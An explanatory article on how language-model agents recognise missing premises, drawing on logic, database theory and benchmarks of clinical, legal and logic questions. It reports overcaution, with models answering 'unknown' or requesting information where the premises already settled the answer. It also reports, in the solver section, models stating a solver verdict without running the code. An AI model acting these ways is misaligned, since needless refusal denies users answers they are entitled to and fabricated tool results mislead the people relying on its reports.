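# How language-model agents recognise missing premises and revise their conclusions

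## When premises settle a question and when they leave it open

A question is underdetermined when the available premises are compatible with more than one answer. A premise is any information a reasoner can reason from, whether it comes from the question itself, earlier conversation, a document or a database search. People often leave premises out, usually without noticing, and language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have to handle the resulting questions. The ideas for doing so come partly from machine learning and partly from much older work in logic and database theory.

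*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests of whether models withhold an answer when they should, gives the example of a dog prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram of body weight. The owner asks how much to give the dog but does not mention its weight.

At this point the question is open. A 4 kg terrier would need 20 mg and a 40 kg retriever 200 mg, and the owner's message fits either dog, so any single number would be a guess. The premises support a conditional answer, which is stated as a function of the missing premise. Here it is 5w milligrams, where w is the dog's weight in kilograms. If the owner then weighs the dog and reports 12 kg, the answer becomes 60 mg. If the owner later finds that the scale reads 2 kg too high, the weight becomes 10 kg and the answer 50 mg. The correction changes only the weight and the dose that depends on it, not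 the prescribed rate of 5 mg per kilogram.

### Settled and underdetermined questions

The usual definition starts from the set of situations that the premises allow. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem by its variables, the constraints that link them, the values already observed and a target variable to solve for. Ω is the set of all complete assignments of values that satisfy both the constraints and the observations. The question is settled if every assignment in Ω gives the target the same value, and underdetermined if two assignments give it different values.

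For the dog, the variables are the weight w and the dose d, and the only constraint is d = 5w. Before anyone weighs her, Ω contains every pair (w, 5w) with a positive weight, so d can take many values. The premise w = 12 reduces Ω to the single pair (12, 60). The gap is the missing premise, or set of premises, that would settle the question whatever its value turned out to be. Here the gap is the weight alone.

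The correction to 10 kg has to replace the old weight. Adding w = 10 while keeping w = 12 would leave Ω empty, because no dog has both weights at once. Removing w = 12 reopens the question, and adding w = 10 settles it again. If the owner reports only that the scale is broken, they have withdrawn a premise without asserting another weight, so the right answer goes back to 5w.

Missing information does not by itself make a question underdetermined. Say the owner knows only that the dog weighs between 11 and 14 kg, and asks whether one 50 mg tablet covers the dose. Every weight in that range calls for at least 55 mg, so the answer is no, and the exact weight makes no difference. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) builds this distinction into its training data. The procedure deletes one sentence containing a number from a problem and asks a language model whether the remainder is still solvable. If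 it is not, the deleted sentence counts as essential, and if it is, the sentence counts as redundant. (The labels are therefore only as good as that model's judgement.)

Definitions differ slightly. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a question as answerable when its context supports exactly one answer and as under-specified otherwise. Taken literally, this definition groups questions that have no supported answer with those that have several. Huang and colleagues assume that the premises are consistent, which excludes contradictions. The difference matters in practice because resolving a contradiction requires giving up a premise, while filling a gap requires finding more information.

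*A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) considers a prompt with two possible answers and premises that entail neither. A reply that picks one is decisive, but the premises neither entail it nor justify preferring it to the other. It can be correct only if an added criterion makes that answer follow. If neither the user nor anything else supports that criterion, the model has supplied it from its own leanings. The argument is close to a restatement of its definitions, but it describes the dog case well. A model that replies "60 mg" at the outset has added the premise that the dog weighs 12 kg. The reply "5w" is not decisive in the paper's sense, but it follows from what the owner wrote.

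### A missing premise and its neighbours

Tests of whether models know when not to answer tend to mix several kinds of question. Kirichenko and colleagues sort their questions into six scenarios, which they describe as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. A missing premise falls under what they call underspecified context, where the question could be answered if the context gave more detail. Four other conditions look like a missing premise, but each needs a different response.

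Premises can settle a question even when one of them is false. If a dog's owner writes that the dose is 5 mg per kilogram, but the label on the bottle gives 0.5 mg, the answer for a 12 kg dog is still 60 mg, which is ten times too much. Asking for more detail about the dog would not help, because the error is in the stated dose per kilogram, and somebody has to challenge that.

A request is ambiguous when it is unclear which question the person means. "How much should I give her?" could refer to one dose or to a whole day's supply. Huang and colleagues distinguish this from underspecification, where the problem is clear but information about the case is missing. They add that ambiguity tends to be noticeable because the request contains the competing readings, whereas nothing in the request marks a missing premise, so a model can assume a value without saying so.

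A premise may also be missing because the model does not know a fact that is recorded elsewhere. Any veterinary handbook may list the drug's usual maximum dose for dogs, yet a particular model may not have learned it or may have learned it wrongly. The model may also lack facts about events after its training ended. If it can search, it may find such facts without asking the owner, but it cannot look up this dog's weight in a handbook.

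Some questions have no documented answer, such as how many days the treatment will add to the dog's life. Kirichenko and colleagues define this class as questions that would remain unanswerable even with further details. Asking for more information is useful when a premise is missing, but here it would waste the owner's time.

Models do not handle these conditions equally well. Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention, which they define to include caveats and partial answers as well as a plain "I don't know". The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, now lag far behind the best. On one set of questions with unknown answers, models abstained almost every time they should have. On MediQ, a set of medical cases with patient details held back, the rate was close to zero, so an average over the two sets would be misleading.

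There is also some evidence from inside the models. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Probes trained on one dataset worked well on others whose questions were unanswerable for the same reason. Scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 for mathematics problems with missing information and from 0.77 to 0.90 for questions about a passage, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. These results fit the idea that a missing premise produces its own pattern of activations, but to show that the pattern is distinct, probes would also have to fail on questions that are unanswerable for a different reason.

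### When an unstated fact counts as false

Suppose a clinic's file on a dog has no entry under "allergies". The dog may have no allergies, or nobody may have asked. The right conclusion depends on how complete the file is.

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave the two readings their current names. Under the closed-world assumption, any basic fact that the database does not contain or imply counts as false. Travellers read airline timetables this way. If no entry shows Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, they conclude that it does not. Under the open-world assumption, a statement counts as true only if the database proves it, false only if the database refutes it, and unknown otherwise.

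In Reiter's example, a school has four teachers, a, b, c and d, and its records show a and b teaching student B. Under the closed-world assumption, c and d do not teach B. Under the open-world assumption, either might, because no record rules it out. To get the intuitive closed-world answer under the open-world assumption, the school would have to record every pairing that does not occur, and such negative facts usually far outnumber the positive ones. The closed-world assumption avoids this work but presumes that the records have no gaps. It can also produce a contradiction, as when a database contains only the statement that a dog is at home or at the clinic. Neither location can be proved, so the closed-world rule implies that the dog is in neither place, which contradicts that statement.

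Most real sources are complete about some matters and incomplete about others. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests whether language models can keep track of this. In one case, a rule permits a software service to deploy if it has passed its unit tests and has approval. The service has passed the tests, but the prompt includes no record of approval. The answer to whether it may deploy is "unknown" in an open world and "false" in a closed world. Under a third, locally closed reading, the prompt lists the kinds of fact for which the record is complete, and the answer is "false" if permission to deploy is on the list and "unknown" if it is not. Each of the 320 scenarios appears under all three readings with the same facts, and the right answer depends on the reading in 192 of them.

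The six models tested came from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta. Their overall accuracy ranged from 71% to nearly 100%, but the share of those 192 scenarios in which a model got all three versions right ranged from 18% for Llama 4 Scout to 99% for Llama 4 Maverick. A rule that treats absence the same way, whatever reading the prompt specifies, scores 70% overall but never gets all three versions of a scenario right.

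Many of the errors were too cautious. When the prompt said the record was complete, so that any fact missing from it counted as false, several models still answered "unknown". In a version where the model had to approve, deny or request information, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 asked for more information in 21% to 23% of the cases where the stated assumption already required a denial. Llama 4 Scout did so in 46%, and Llama 4 Maverick never did. The scenarios come from templates and the prompts state the rule, so these figures measure whether a model follows a given rule about missing facts. An agent reading a clinic's file would first have to work out which rule applies.

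### Why some assumptions stay unstated

Taken strictly, the definition of a settled question would leave nearly every practical question open, because premises rarely exclude every situation that could change the answer. The 60 mg answer, for example, assumes that the scale works, that the vet wrote the rate correctly and that the dog has not already had today's dose. The owner stated none of this.

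John McCarthy's *Missionaries and Cannibals* (1980) discusses a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. A listener proposes walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the listener replies, "Well, they don't say there isn't a bridge". If bridges are excluded, the listener suggests a helicopter, and if given the standard solution, the listener objects that the boat might leak. No finite list of exclusions can rule out every such objection, but people don't need one because they assume the situation is normal until something indicates otherwise.

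A set of premises strictly entails a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. McCarthy's *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (1980) explains that extra premises can only remove situations, so they cannot overturn an entailed conclusion. "The boat will get them across" is not entailed, because news of a leak overturns it without making any earlier premise false. Such an inference is called defeasible, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), defeasible inferences are common in medical diagnosis and everyday reasoning.

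A model may presume that a scale works but not that a dog weighs 12 kg. Scales normally work, and most people would presume so without discussion. Dogs vary so much in weight that a typical value would be badly wrong for many of them, and the dose would be wrong in the same proportion. A presumption is also safer when an exception would probably have come to light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of people who conclude that they have no sister because they would surely know if they did. The same reasoning supports presuming that a patient has no allergies if the clinic always asks about them.

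There is no sharp line between questions that premises settle and questions they leave open. McCarthy thought that someone solving a river-crossing puzzle may infer that nothing unmentioned exists, but that at a real river the same inference is only a hypothesis to check. Whether a question is settled therefore depends on both the stated premises and what people normally presume, and reasonable people can disagree about those presumptions. Benchmarks with formal answer keys avoid this problem by listing every variable and rule that counts.

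### Models, agents and traces

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it produces replies by the same kind of prediction. A language-model agent is a language model working in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, such as to search a file or ask the user a question. Software called the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model can see, and the model continues from there. The harness also controls what stays in the context. If it has cut the message in which the owner gave a weight an hour ago, the model can no longer use that weight as a premise.

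Many current models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before their final answer. The trace may contain a remark such as "the weight is not given", which researchers can compare with the final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues cautiously describe traces as text "intended to reflect" a model's thinking. A trace can leave out things that influenced the answer.

Much of the skill behind these traces comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known solution, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Gu and colleagues observe that this procedure often assumes that a valid solution exists. When every training problem has one, training never rewards the model for replying that a premise is missing.

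Researchers sometimes describe a model that notices a gap as "aware" of it, or speak of its self-awareness. Here, this means keeping track of what the premises do and do not support, and does not imply consciousness. Huang and colleagues, for example, score "awareness of underspecification" as yes or no, according to whether the model recognises in its reasoning trace that more information is needed, even if it does not name the missing item. The plainer term is detection, which is separate from calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

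## Checking whether incomplete information is enough

Information is incomplete when something relevant is missing, and insufficient when the missing part could change the answer. The dog owner's range of 11 to 14 kg was incomplete, but it was enough to rule out a single 50 mg tablet. An agent has to work out how the missing information could affect the answer. Otherwise it could refuse questions like this one because a detail is missing, or guess when the available information doesn't settle the answer.

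### Trying out the missing values

A completion is any way of filling in the missing values that is consistent with the premises. The check compares the answers that different completions give. If two completions give different answers, that proves the question is open. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in models that process images, justifies each "unknown" label with one completion that makes the claim true and another that makes it false.

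Proving that a question is settled is harder, because the proof has to cover every completion. Ten unrecorded yes-or-no facts have 1,024 completions, and an unrecorded weight has infinitely many. Filling in the most likely value will often give the right answer, but it checks only one completion, so it does not show whether a less likely value would change the answer.

Upper and lower bounds often make the full search unnecessary. A dog's dose rises with its weight, so if an 11 kg dog needs more than 50 mg, every heavier dog does too. Checking only the bounds fails when the answer can change and then change back. Suppose a flea treatment comes in a medium size for dogs of 10 to 20 kg, and the owner knows only that the dog weighs between 8 and 25 kg. The medium size is wrong at both ends of that range but right at 15 kg.

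Algebra can also cover infinitely many completions at once. If two dogs weigh 30 kg together and the dose is 5 mg per kilogram, they need 150 mg in total, even though neither dog's own dose is known. Causal inference, the study of what data can reveal about cause and effect, has a precise version of this idea. An effect is "identifiable" if every causal model that fits the assumed causal graph and the available data gives it the same value. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (2026) has an example with four variables, X, Z, W and T. The data give the joint distributions of three pairs, but not of W and T. They still determine the joint distribution of W and T, without determining that of all four variables. The proof sets up a linear equation for the unknown quantities and shows that every solution gives the same result.

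*Local Covariate Selection for Average Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) gives rules for deciding whether observed patterns of dependence establish a causal effect, establish that there is none, or leave the question open.

For many problems in logic and arithmetic, a program called a solver can do the search. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to use a solver called Z3. To test a claim, the solver looks for a situation that satisfies the premises alone, then the premises and the claim, and then the premises and the claim's negation. The claim is "possible but not forced" if the last two searches both succeed, and settled if only one does. The first search checks for contradictory premises, which have no completions, so "every completion agrees" would be true of any claim. A solver can also time out, which does not show that the question is open.

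*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) gives another definition of sufficiency, based on how often a particular model answers correctly with the information, so the same information can be enough for one model and too little for another. This measure is useful for deciding whether to look for more information, but it can count information as sufficient when the model has only made a lucky assumption. For example, a model that always assumes a dog weighs 12 kg would be right every time about a 12 kg dog, even if the information given doesn't determine the answer.

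### Clinical scores with missing items

Medical scores are a clean test of this ability, because doctors often add up points for a patient's findings and compare the total with a threshold. The CHADS2 score, for example, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for a previous stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke"). A total of 2 or more means high risk.

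*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) uses clinical scores to test whether models can tell when a decision is possible. S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest totals that the recorded findings allow, and T is the threshold for meeting the criterion. If S_min ≥ T, the patient meets the criterion. If S_max < T, the patient does not. If S_min < T ≤ S_max, the recorded findings are not enough to decide.

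If a patient's file shows hypertension and diabetes but doesn't mention the other items, S_min is 1 + 1 = 2, which reaches the threshold. The missing findings could raise the total to as much as 6 but can't lower it, so the patient is at high risk. For a 68-year-old with hypertension but no heart failure or diabetes, whose file doesn't mention stroke, the total is 1 without a previous stroke and 3 with one. The threshold of 2 lies between these totals, so the available information doesn't determine whether the patient is at high risk, even if a previous stroke is unlikely.

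Adding up the maximum points for each missing item can make the range of possible scores too wide when the items depend on each other. For example, CHA2DS2-VASc, a longer version of the score, gives one point for ages 65 to 74 and two for 75 or over. If the age is missing, adding both maximums gives 3 points, although nobody can score more than 2 for age. A range that is too wide can make a settled case look open, but not the reverse.

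The benchmark covers 16 scoring systems and 188 cases. The information is complete in 64 cases, incomplete but enough to settle the decision in 60, and incomplete in a way that leaves the decision open in 64. Watanabe and colleagues first had eight models explain each scoring system, then tested each model only on the systems it explained correctly, so that ignorance of the rules would not count as a failure to reason. The models chose between "Met", "Not met" and "Unable to determine". The researchers asked only for a verdict in one prompt, asked the model to think step by step in a second, and added a strongly worded instruction to choose "Unable to determine" when unsure in a third.

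With complete information, models were right in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. They were right in 71% to 98% of incomplete but settled cases, and in 9% to 75% of open ones. The table gives the share of correct answers on incomplete cases under the plain prompt, the cautious prompt and a prompt with worked examples.

| Model | Settled, plain | Settled, cautious | Settled, examples | Open, plain | Open, cautious | Open, examples |
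|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| o3-pro | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
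| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

A physician analysed 245 errors from the step-by-step prompt. In 186 of them, the model had assumed plausible values for the missing items. One case concerned a man with acute pancreatitis, whose severity was scored on a scale where 3 points mean severe disease. His four recorded items earned no points and four laboratory values were missing, so his total could be anything from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Pro noted that three of the missing values would have to be abnormal to reach the threshold, but it judged this unlikely because the recorded values looked normal, and answered "Not met".

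Another 41 errors came from treating missing information as decisive in itself. GPT-5.2 correctly gave a newborn 7 points on the Apgar score, where 7 or more is normal, but muscle tone was missing. Muscle tone can only add points, so the total had to be between 7 and 9, but the model still answered "Unable to determine".

According to Watanabe and colleagues, prompts that made models abstain more on open cases also made them abstain needlessly on settled ones. But with the cautious prompt instead of the plain one, seven of the eight models improved on open cases, and only GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick got worse on settled ones. Across all models and the three prompts, the two scores were weakly correlated (−0.35, p = 0.097). Even with the cautious prompt, every model was wrong on at least a quarter of the open cases.

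Self-review did not help either. In a separate session, each model judged whether its earlier answers were correct. With the plain prompt, o3-pro approved 61 of its 64 answers to open cases, and only 23 of those 61 were right.

Spelling out the procedure helped far more. The prompt with worked examples included instructions to compute S_min and S_max and compare them with the threshold, and it used a scoring system that was not in the test. Accuracy on open cases rose to between 88% and 98%. The models could evidently do the check but rarely set it up on their own. Watanabe and colleagues doubt that such prompts are a practical remedy, since a patient or trainee may not know how to write one. This is less of a problem for developers, who can put the instructions in an agent's harness once.

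The examples may also have helped by treating a finding that the file does not mention as possibly present or absent. The other prompts do not specify how to interpret unmentioned findings. Some doctors would take a history with no mention of diabetes to mean that the patient does not have it, so a few of the supposed errors may reflect a different convention. This convention cannot justify the pancreatitis answer, because an unreported blood test cannot be assumed to be normal.

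### Deciding claims before the facts are in

In law, officials must often decide whether a file contains enough facts to support a ruling or whether they need to gather more. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits with help from Colorado's labour department. In 56% of the questions, they withheld facts that the decision required. They gave the relevant law and official guidance to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and Google's document tool NotebookLM.

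The systems answered 84% to 90% of the complete cases correctly, but recognised only 8% to 30% of the incomplete ones. They noticed gaps more often when more facts were missing. GPT 5.2 deferred in 70% of cases with four missing facts, while Sonnet 4.5 deferred in 7% of cases with one missing fact. Detailed instructions to withhold a decision raised GPT 5.2's score on incomplete cases from 30% to 90%, but lowered its score on complete cases from 85% to 68%. Afane and colleagues did better with a system that lists the legal requirements, matches each one to the facts and then reviews the gaps. It scored 89% on both complete and incomplete cases when running on Sonnet 4.5.

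Their test has no cases where facts are missing but the outcome is already settled, so an agent could score perfectly by deferring whenever a fact was missing. Their formal rule would also defer every time, because it allows a decision only when the facts support every requirement. But if a disqualification rule requires five conditions and the worker's file disproves one, the rule cannot apply, whatever the other four turn out to be. The system's final review rightly checks whether a gap could affect the outcome, but the test cannot show how well it does this.

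### True, false and unknown

Logic benchmarks have long included such settled cases in questions about whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given some premises. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a model may answer "unknown". The premises may entail neither the conclusion nor its negation, or the model may have failed to find a proof that exists. One cannot tell which reason applies from the label alone.

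Researchers tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 204 problems from FOLIO, a collection of short stories with matching logical formulas. The models saw only the formulas and could not write out their reasoning. Among problems whose premises did determine an answer, GPT-5.2 labelled 41.5% unknown and Sonnet 4.5 labelled 72.6% unknown. One remedy relies on the rule that a conclusion and its negation must have opposite labels unless both are unknown. The procedure queries the model about each separately, then again where the answers are unclear. It reduced the two error rates to 36.3% and 53.3%, but required four to five model calls per problem. Sonnet 4.5 also wrongly gave definite answers to 21 of the 69 problems whose premises did not determine an answer, up from 13 without the procedure.

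Asking a model whether it can verify a claim and, separately, whether it can refute it also distinguishes gaps from contradictions. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) do this in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*. Being able to do neither indicates a gap, and being able to do both indicates a contradiction, though in their work these are in what the model has learned, not in the premises of a prompt.

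Offering a model a third option may affect its accuracy more than the word "unknown" does. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as a choice to true-or-false logic problems that all had definite answers. Accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the current version of the study, which tests DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It fell by nearly the same amount when the added choice was an unrelated word such as "Cerulean".

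Ling and colleagues conclude that models abstain on problems they can solve. After removing the "Unknown" option and repeating the problems on which models had abstained, they measured an accuracy of about 66%. This supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because a model that could solve a third of the problems and had a 50% chance of guessing each of the others correctly would score about the same. The models chose "Unknown" much more often when it was correct, and among instruction-tuned Gemma models, the larger ones overused it less.

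Models thus tended to be too cautious on these logic problems and too decisive about patients and benefit claims. One possible reason is that models can more easily guess plausible values for missing information in a medical or legal case than in a formula. The prompts and models also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Newer models do much better than older ones on at least one kind of logic problem. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) generated sets of rules that can contain loops, such as "the alarm is on if the override is off" together with "the override is on if the alarm is off". Two situations satisfy both rules, one with only the alarm on and one with only the override on. Under the skeptical reading, a conclusion counts as true only if it holds in every such situation. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no errors on 120 sets of rules under this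 reading and three others. Three older open-weight models scored between 61% and 67% on the skeptical reading.

Even those scores overstate the older models' ability. Some loops have no consistent solution, so the skeptical answer is automatically "yes", and a model can answer correctly without detecting the loop. Two of the older models answered 23 and 25 of 30 such problems correctly. When asked instead whether the conclusion held in at least one situation, they got only 3 and 2 of the same 30 right.

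When the prompt did not specify a reading, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a definite answer only if at least one consistent solution existed and all solutions agreed. Otherwise, they replied that they could not tell. They therefore applied the completion check, including its guard against contradictory premises, without being told to. The puzzles were artificial and of a fixed size, with every rule written out, so the result does not show that these models would avoid guessing the result of a patient's missing blood test.

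### Handing the check to a solver

A solver can make weaker models more accurate. Bao and colleagues had the three older models translate the rules into a formal program, then let a solver find the answer. Accuracy on 44 rule sets rose from 59% to 95%, from 49% to 74% and from 62% to 89%. Many of the remaining errors came from translations that the solver could not read.

A readable translation can still be wrong. Ganguly and colleagues point out that a solver checks only the formal version it receives, so if the model leaves out or changes a premise, the solver may give a valid answer to a different question. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that models added assumptions with no basis in the source text, such as an assumption of harm. This is the same mistake as filling in a patient's missing test result, but it is harder to spot because the solver's verdict does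 follow from the altered premises.

The same study found that some models output a solver verdict without running the code. They labelled a conclusion as following from the text or contradicting it when the solver returned "neutral". A harness can prevent this by running the solver and recording the result directly. Someone still has to compare the translation with the original text to catch an invented premise.

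## Why a confidence score does not reveal a missing premise

A model's stated confidence helps to predict which answers are wrong, but a single score cannot distinguish a wrong answer from a question that the available premises leave open. A developer who skips the solver and asks the model how sure it is therefore cannot tell from low confidence alone whether a premise is missing.

### What calibration measures

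Let ŷ be a model's answer to a question, y the correct answer and c the confidence the model gives, from 0 to 1. By the standard definition, which Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, apply to medical questions, a model is calibrated if, for every p,

P(ŷ = y | c = p) = p.

When a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure how far a model falls short of this with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sort the answers into bands by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the differences, weighting each band by its number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 50 answers with 90% confidence, of which 35 are right. The first band has no error and the second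 has an error of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so the overall error is (100 × 0 + 50 × 0.2) / 150, or about 0.07.

Calibration describes a whole set of answers. Imagine 100 questions, of which 50 are settled and 50 are open between two equally likely answers. The model gets every settled question right and guesses correctly on half of the open ones. If it reports 75% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, because 75 of its 100 answers are right. But its confidence score is the same for open and settled questions.

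A more discriminating model would give 100% for the settled questions and 50% for the open ones, but a calibrated model can be less confident about a settled question than an open one. If someone draws a ball, unseen, from an urn with 90 red balls and 10 white ones, "90% red" is a calibrated answer, since about 90% of such draws produce a red ball. The colour is still open, because the premises allow either one. The two numbers in 4,817 × 3,962 settle the product, which is 19,084,954. But a model working without a calculator might get only 70% of such products right, so its calibrated confidence would be 70%. The settled question has the lower score, so no confidence threshold would sort these two correctly. To find the ball's colour, the model needs to look at the ball or ask someone who has, but to check the product it only needs to redo the calculation.

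A confidence score does not identify what is missing. If a model is 60% confident in a dose for a dog, its doubt could come from the dog's unknown weight, an unclear prescription or uncertain recall of a fact about the drug. Huang and colleagues point out that a model has to recognise what is missing before it can ask for the information or order a test to find it.

Good calibration on ordinary questions guarantees little about how a model will respond when the correct answer is not among the options. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested GPT-5, now an older model, on 500 medical exam questions. It answered 82.8% correctly, with an average confidence of 80.9%. When they replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", GPT-5 chose the replacement only 19.2% of the time. GPT-4o, which had been clearly overconfident on the original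 questions, chose it 38.2% of the time. This is a poor test of whether models recognise missing premises, because replacing an option removes nothing from the description of the patient. The question still had an answer, and a model that identified that answer could reasonably reject the replacement option as false.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) provides more direct evidence, which partly supports confidence scores. Stated confidence was about 4.8 points lower when information was missing, although conflicting information made no significant difference. Confidence was also about 5.2 points lower on incorrect answers than on correct ones. A drop of five points could therefore mean that information is missing or that the model has made an ordinary mistake.

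### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians represent uncertain beliefs as probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. They could object that the problem lies in using a single number, and that probabilities can do everything the idea of a missing premise does. Suppose an agent has probabilities for the possible values of an unknown x, such as a dog's weight, and for each answer y given each value. Then

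P(y | premises) = Σₓ P(x | premises) × P(y | premises, x).

An open question is one where this distribution is spread over more than one answer. If fixing x always leaves a single answer, then x is the gap. The agent can also work out how much learning x is worth. Let U(a, x) be how good the result of action a is when the unknown has value x. The value of the information is

Σₓ P(x) × maxₐ U(a, x) − maxₐ Σₓ P(x) × U(a, x),

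which is the average result of choosing after learning x, minus the best average result of choosing now.

For the urn, suppose a correct guess wins £1 and a wrong one loses £1. Guessing red is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = £0.80 on average, while looking first guarantees £1, so a look is worth £0.20. If a wrong guess loses £9 instead, guessing red is worth 0.9 − 0.9 = £0 on average, and a look is worth £1.

The Bayesian approach has an advantage over the check described earlier, under which a question is open if any two completions disagree, however unlikely one of them is. A Bayesian agent can ignore the chance that the scale is broken because that chance is small and checking is not worth the effort, so it does not need a separate list of things to assume.

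An agent with accurate probabilities for all the relevant unknowns, and a good idea of the stakes, could detect gaps and choose questions without any further theory, so much of the objection is right. But a confidence score contains only one of those probabilities and none of the stakes. In the urn example, a look is worth five times as much in the second game as in the first, even though the confidence is 90% in both.

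The objection also depends on the reasoner never making logical mistakes. Such a reasoner assigns the correct product of two known numbers a probability of 1 from the start, so if its probability is spread over several answers, information must be missing. A language model can spread its probability over several answers because it multiplies badly, even when both numbers are given.

The dog owner's message also contains nothing about how common 4 kg terriers are, so a model has to add its own assumptions about dogs to turn the message into a distribution of doses. Two models with different assumptions would produce different distributions, but both could still give the conditional answer, 5w.

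Asking a model the same question several times gives an estimate of its distribution of answers. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, Van Buuren (2026) did this with the small model GPT-4o-mini, using 400 questions about short passages. Van Buuren removed part or all of each passage and drew ten answers each time. Confidence was the share of answers that matched the most common one. Spread was the entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answer k. Entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two.

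As the Bayesian view predicts, entropy rose as more of the passage disappeared. Confidence fell much more slowly than accuracy. For 148 questions that clearly depended on the passage, accuracy without it was 5%, but the most common answer still made up 52% of the sample on average. (These 148 questions were partly selected for having high entropy without the passage, so only the full set is fair evidence for entropy.)

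For 41 of the 400 questions, however, the model was always right with the passage and gave the same wrong answer every time without it. One question asked what AFC stands for, and the passage was about American football. Without the passage, the model kept answering "Asian Football Confederation". By Bayesian standards the model's probabilities were bad, since a sensible reader would give some weight to the American Football Conference, but someone monitoring only the spread of the answers would have seen nothing wrong.

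### The balance and the weight of evidence

Two equal probabilities can rest on different amounts of evidence. Suppose one coin has landed heads once in two tosses and another has landed heads 20 times in 40. If an observer starts by treating every bias as equally likely, then after k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.5 for both coins. If each coin then lands heads once more, the probability rises to 0.6 for the first coin but only to about 0.51 for the second.

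The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of the evidence, which is how far it favours one conclusion over another, from its weight, which is how much relevant evidence there is. In *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, Peden (2018) considers how to measure weight using probabilities that are not exact figures. Keynes doubted that weight mattered much in practice and saw no clear rule for when to stop collecting evidence.

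Weight can be expressed in Bayesian terms, because the full distribution over each coin's possible bias is much narrower after 40 tosses than after two. The figure of 0.5 does not include this difference. Weight also does not show whether a premise is missing. The proportion of red balls in the urn is known exactly, so watching other people draw balls and put them back would not change the 90% at all, but looking at the ball in question would change it to 0% or 100%. When weight is high, more evidence of the same kind would make little difference, but some other fact could still overturn the answer.

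In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep track of the weight of evidence. The nine open-weight models they used had 8 to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They gave each model the results of a series of coin tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails. They then added the same new tosses in each case and measured how far the model's estimate moved. A smaller move means the model gave the earlier tosses more weight.

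For an ideal reasoner, 64 old tosses count for as much as 64 new ones, whether they are listed or summarised. In the models, the old tosses counted for as much as 20 to 53 new ones when listed and 9 to 151 when summarised. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Li and colleagues also compared six models in cases where the list and the summary had led to almost the same estimate. In five of the six, 16 new tosses still moved the two estimates by clearly different amounts.

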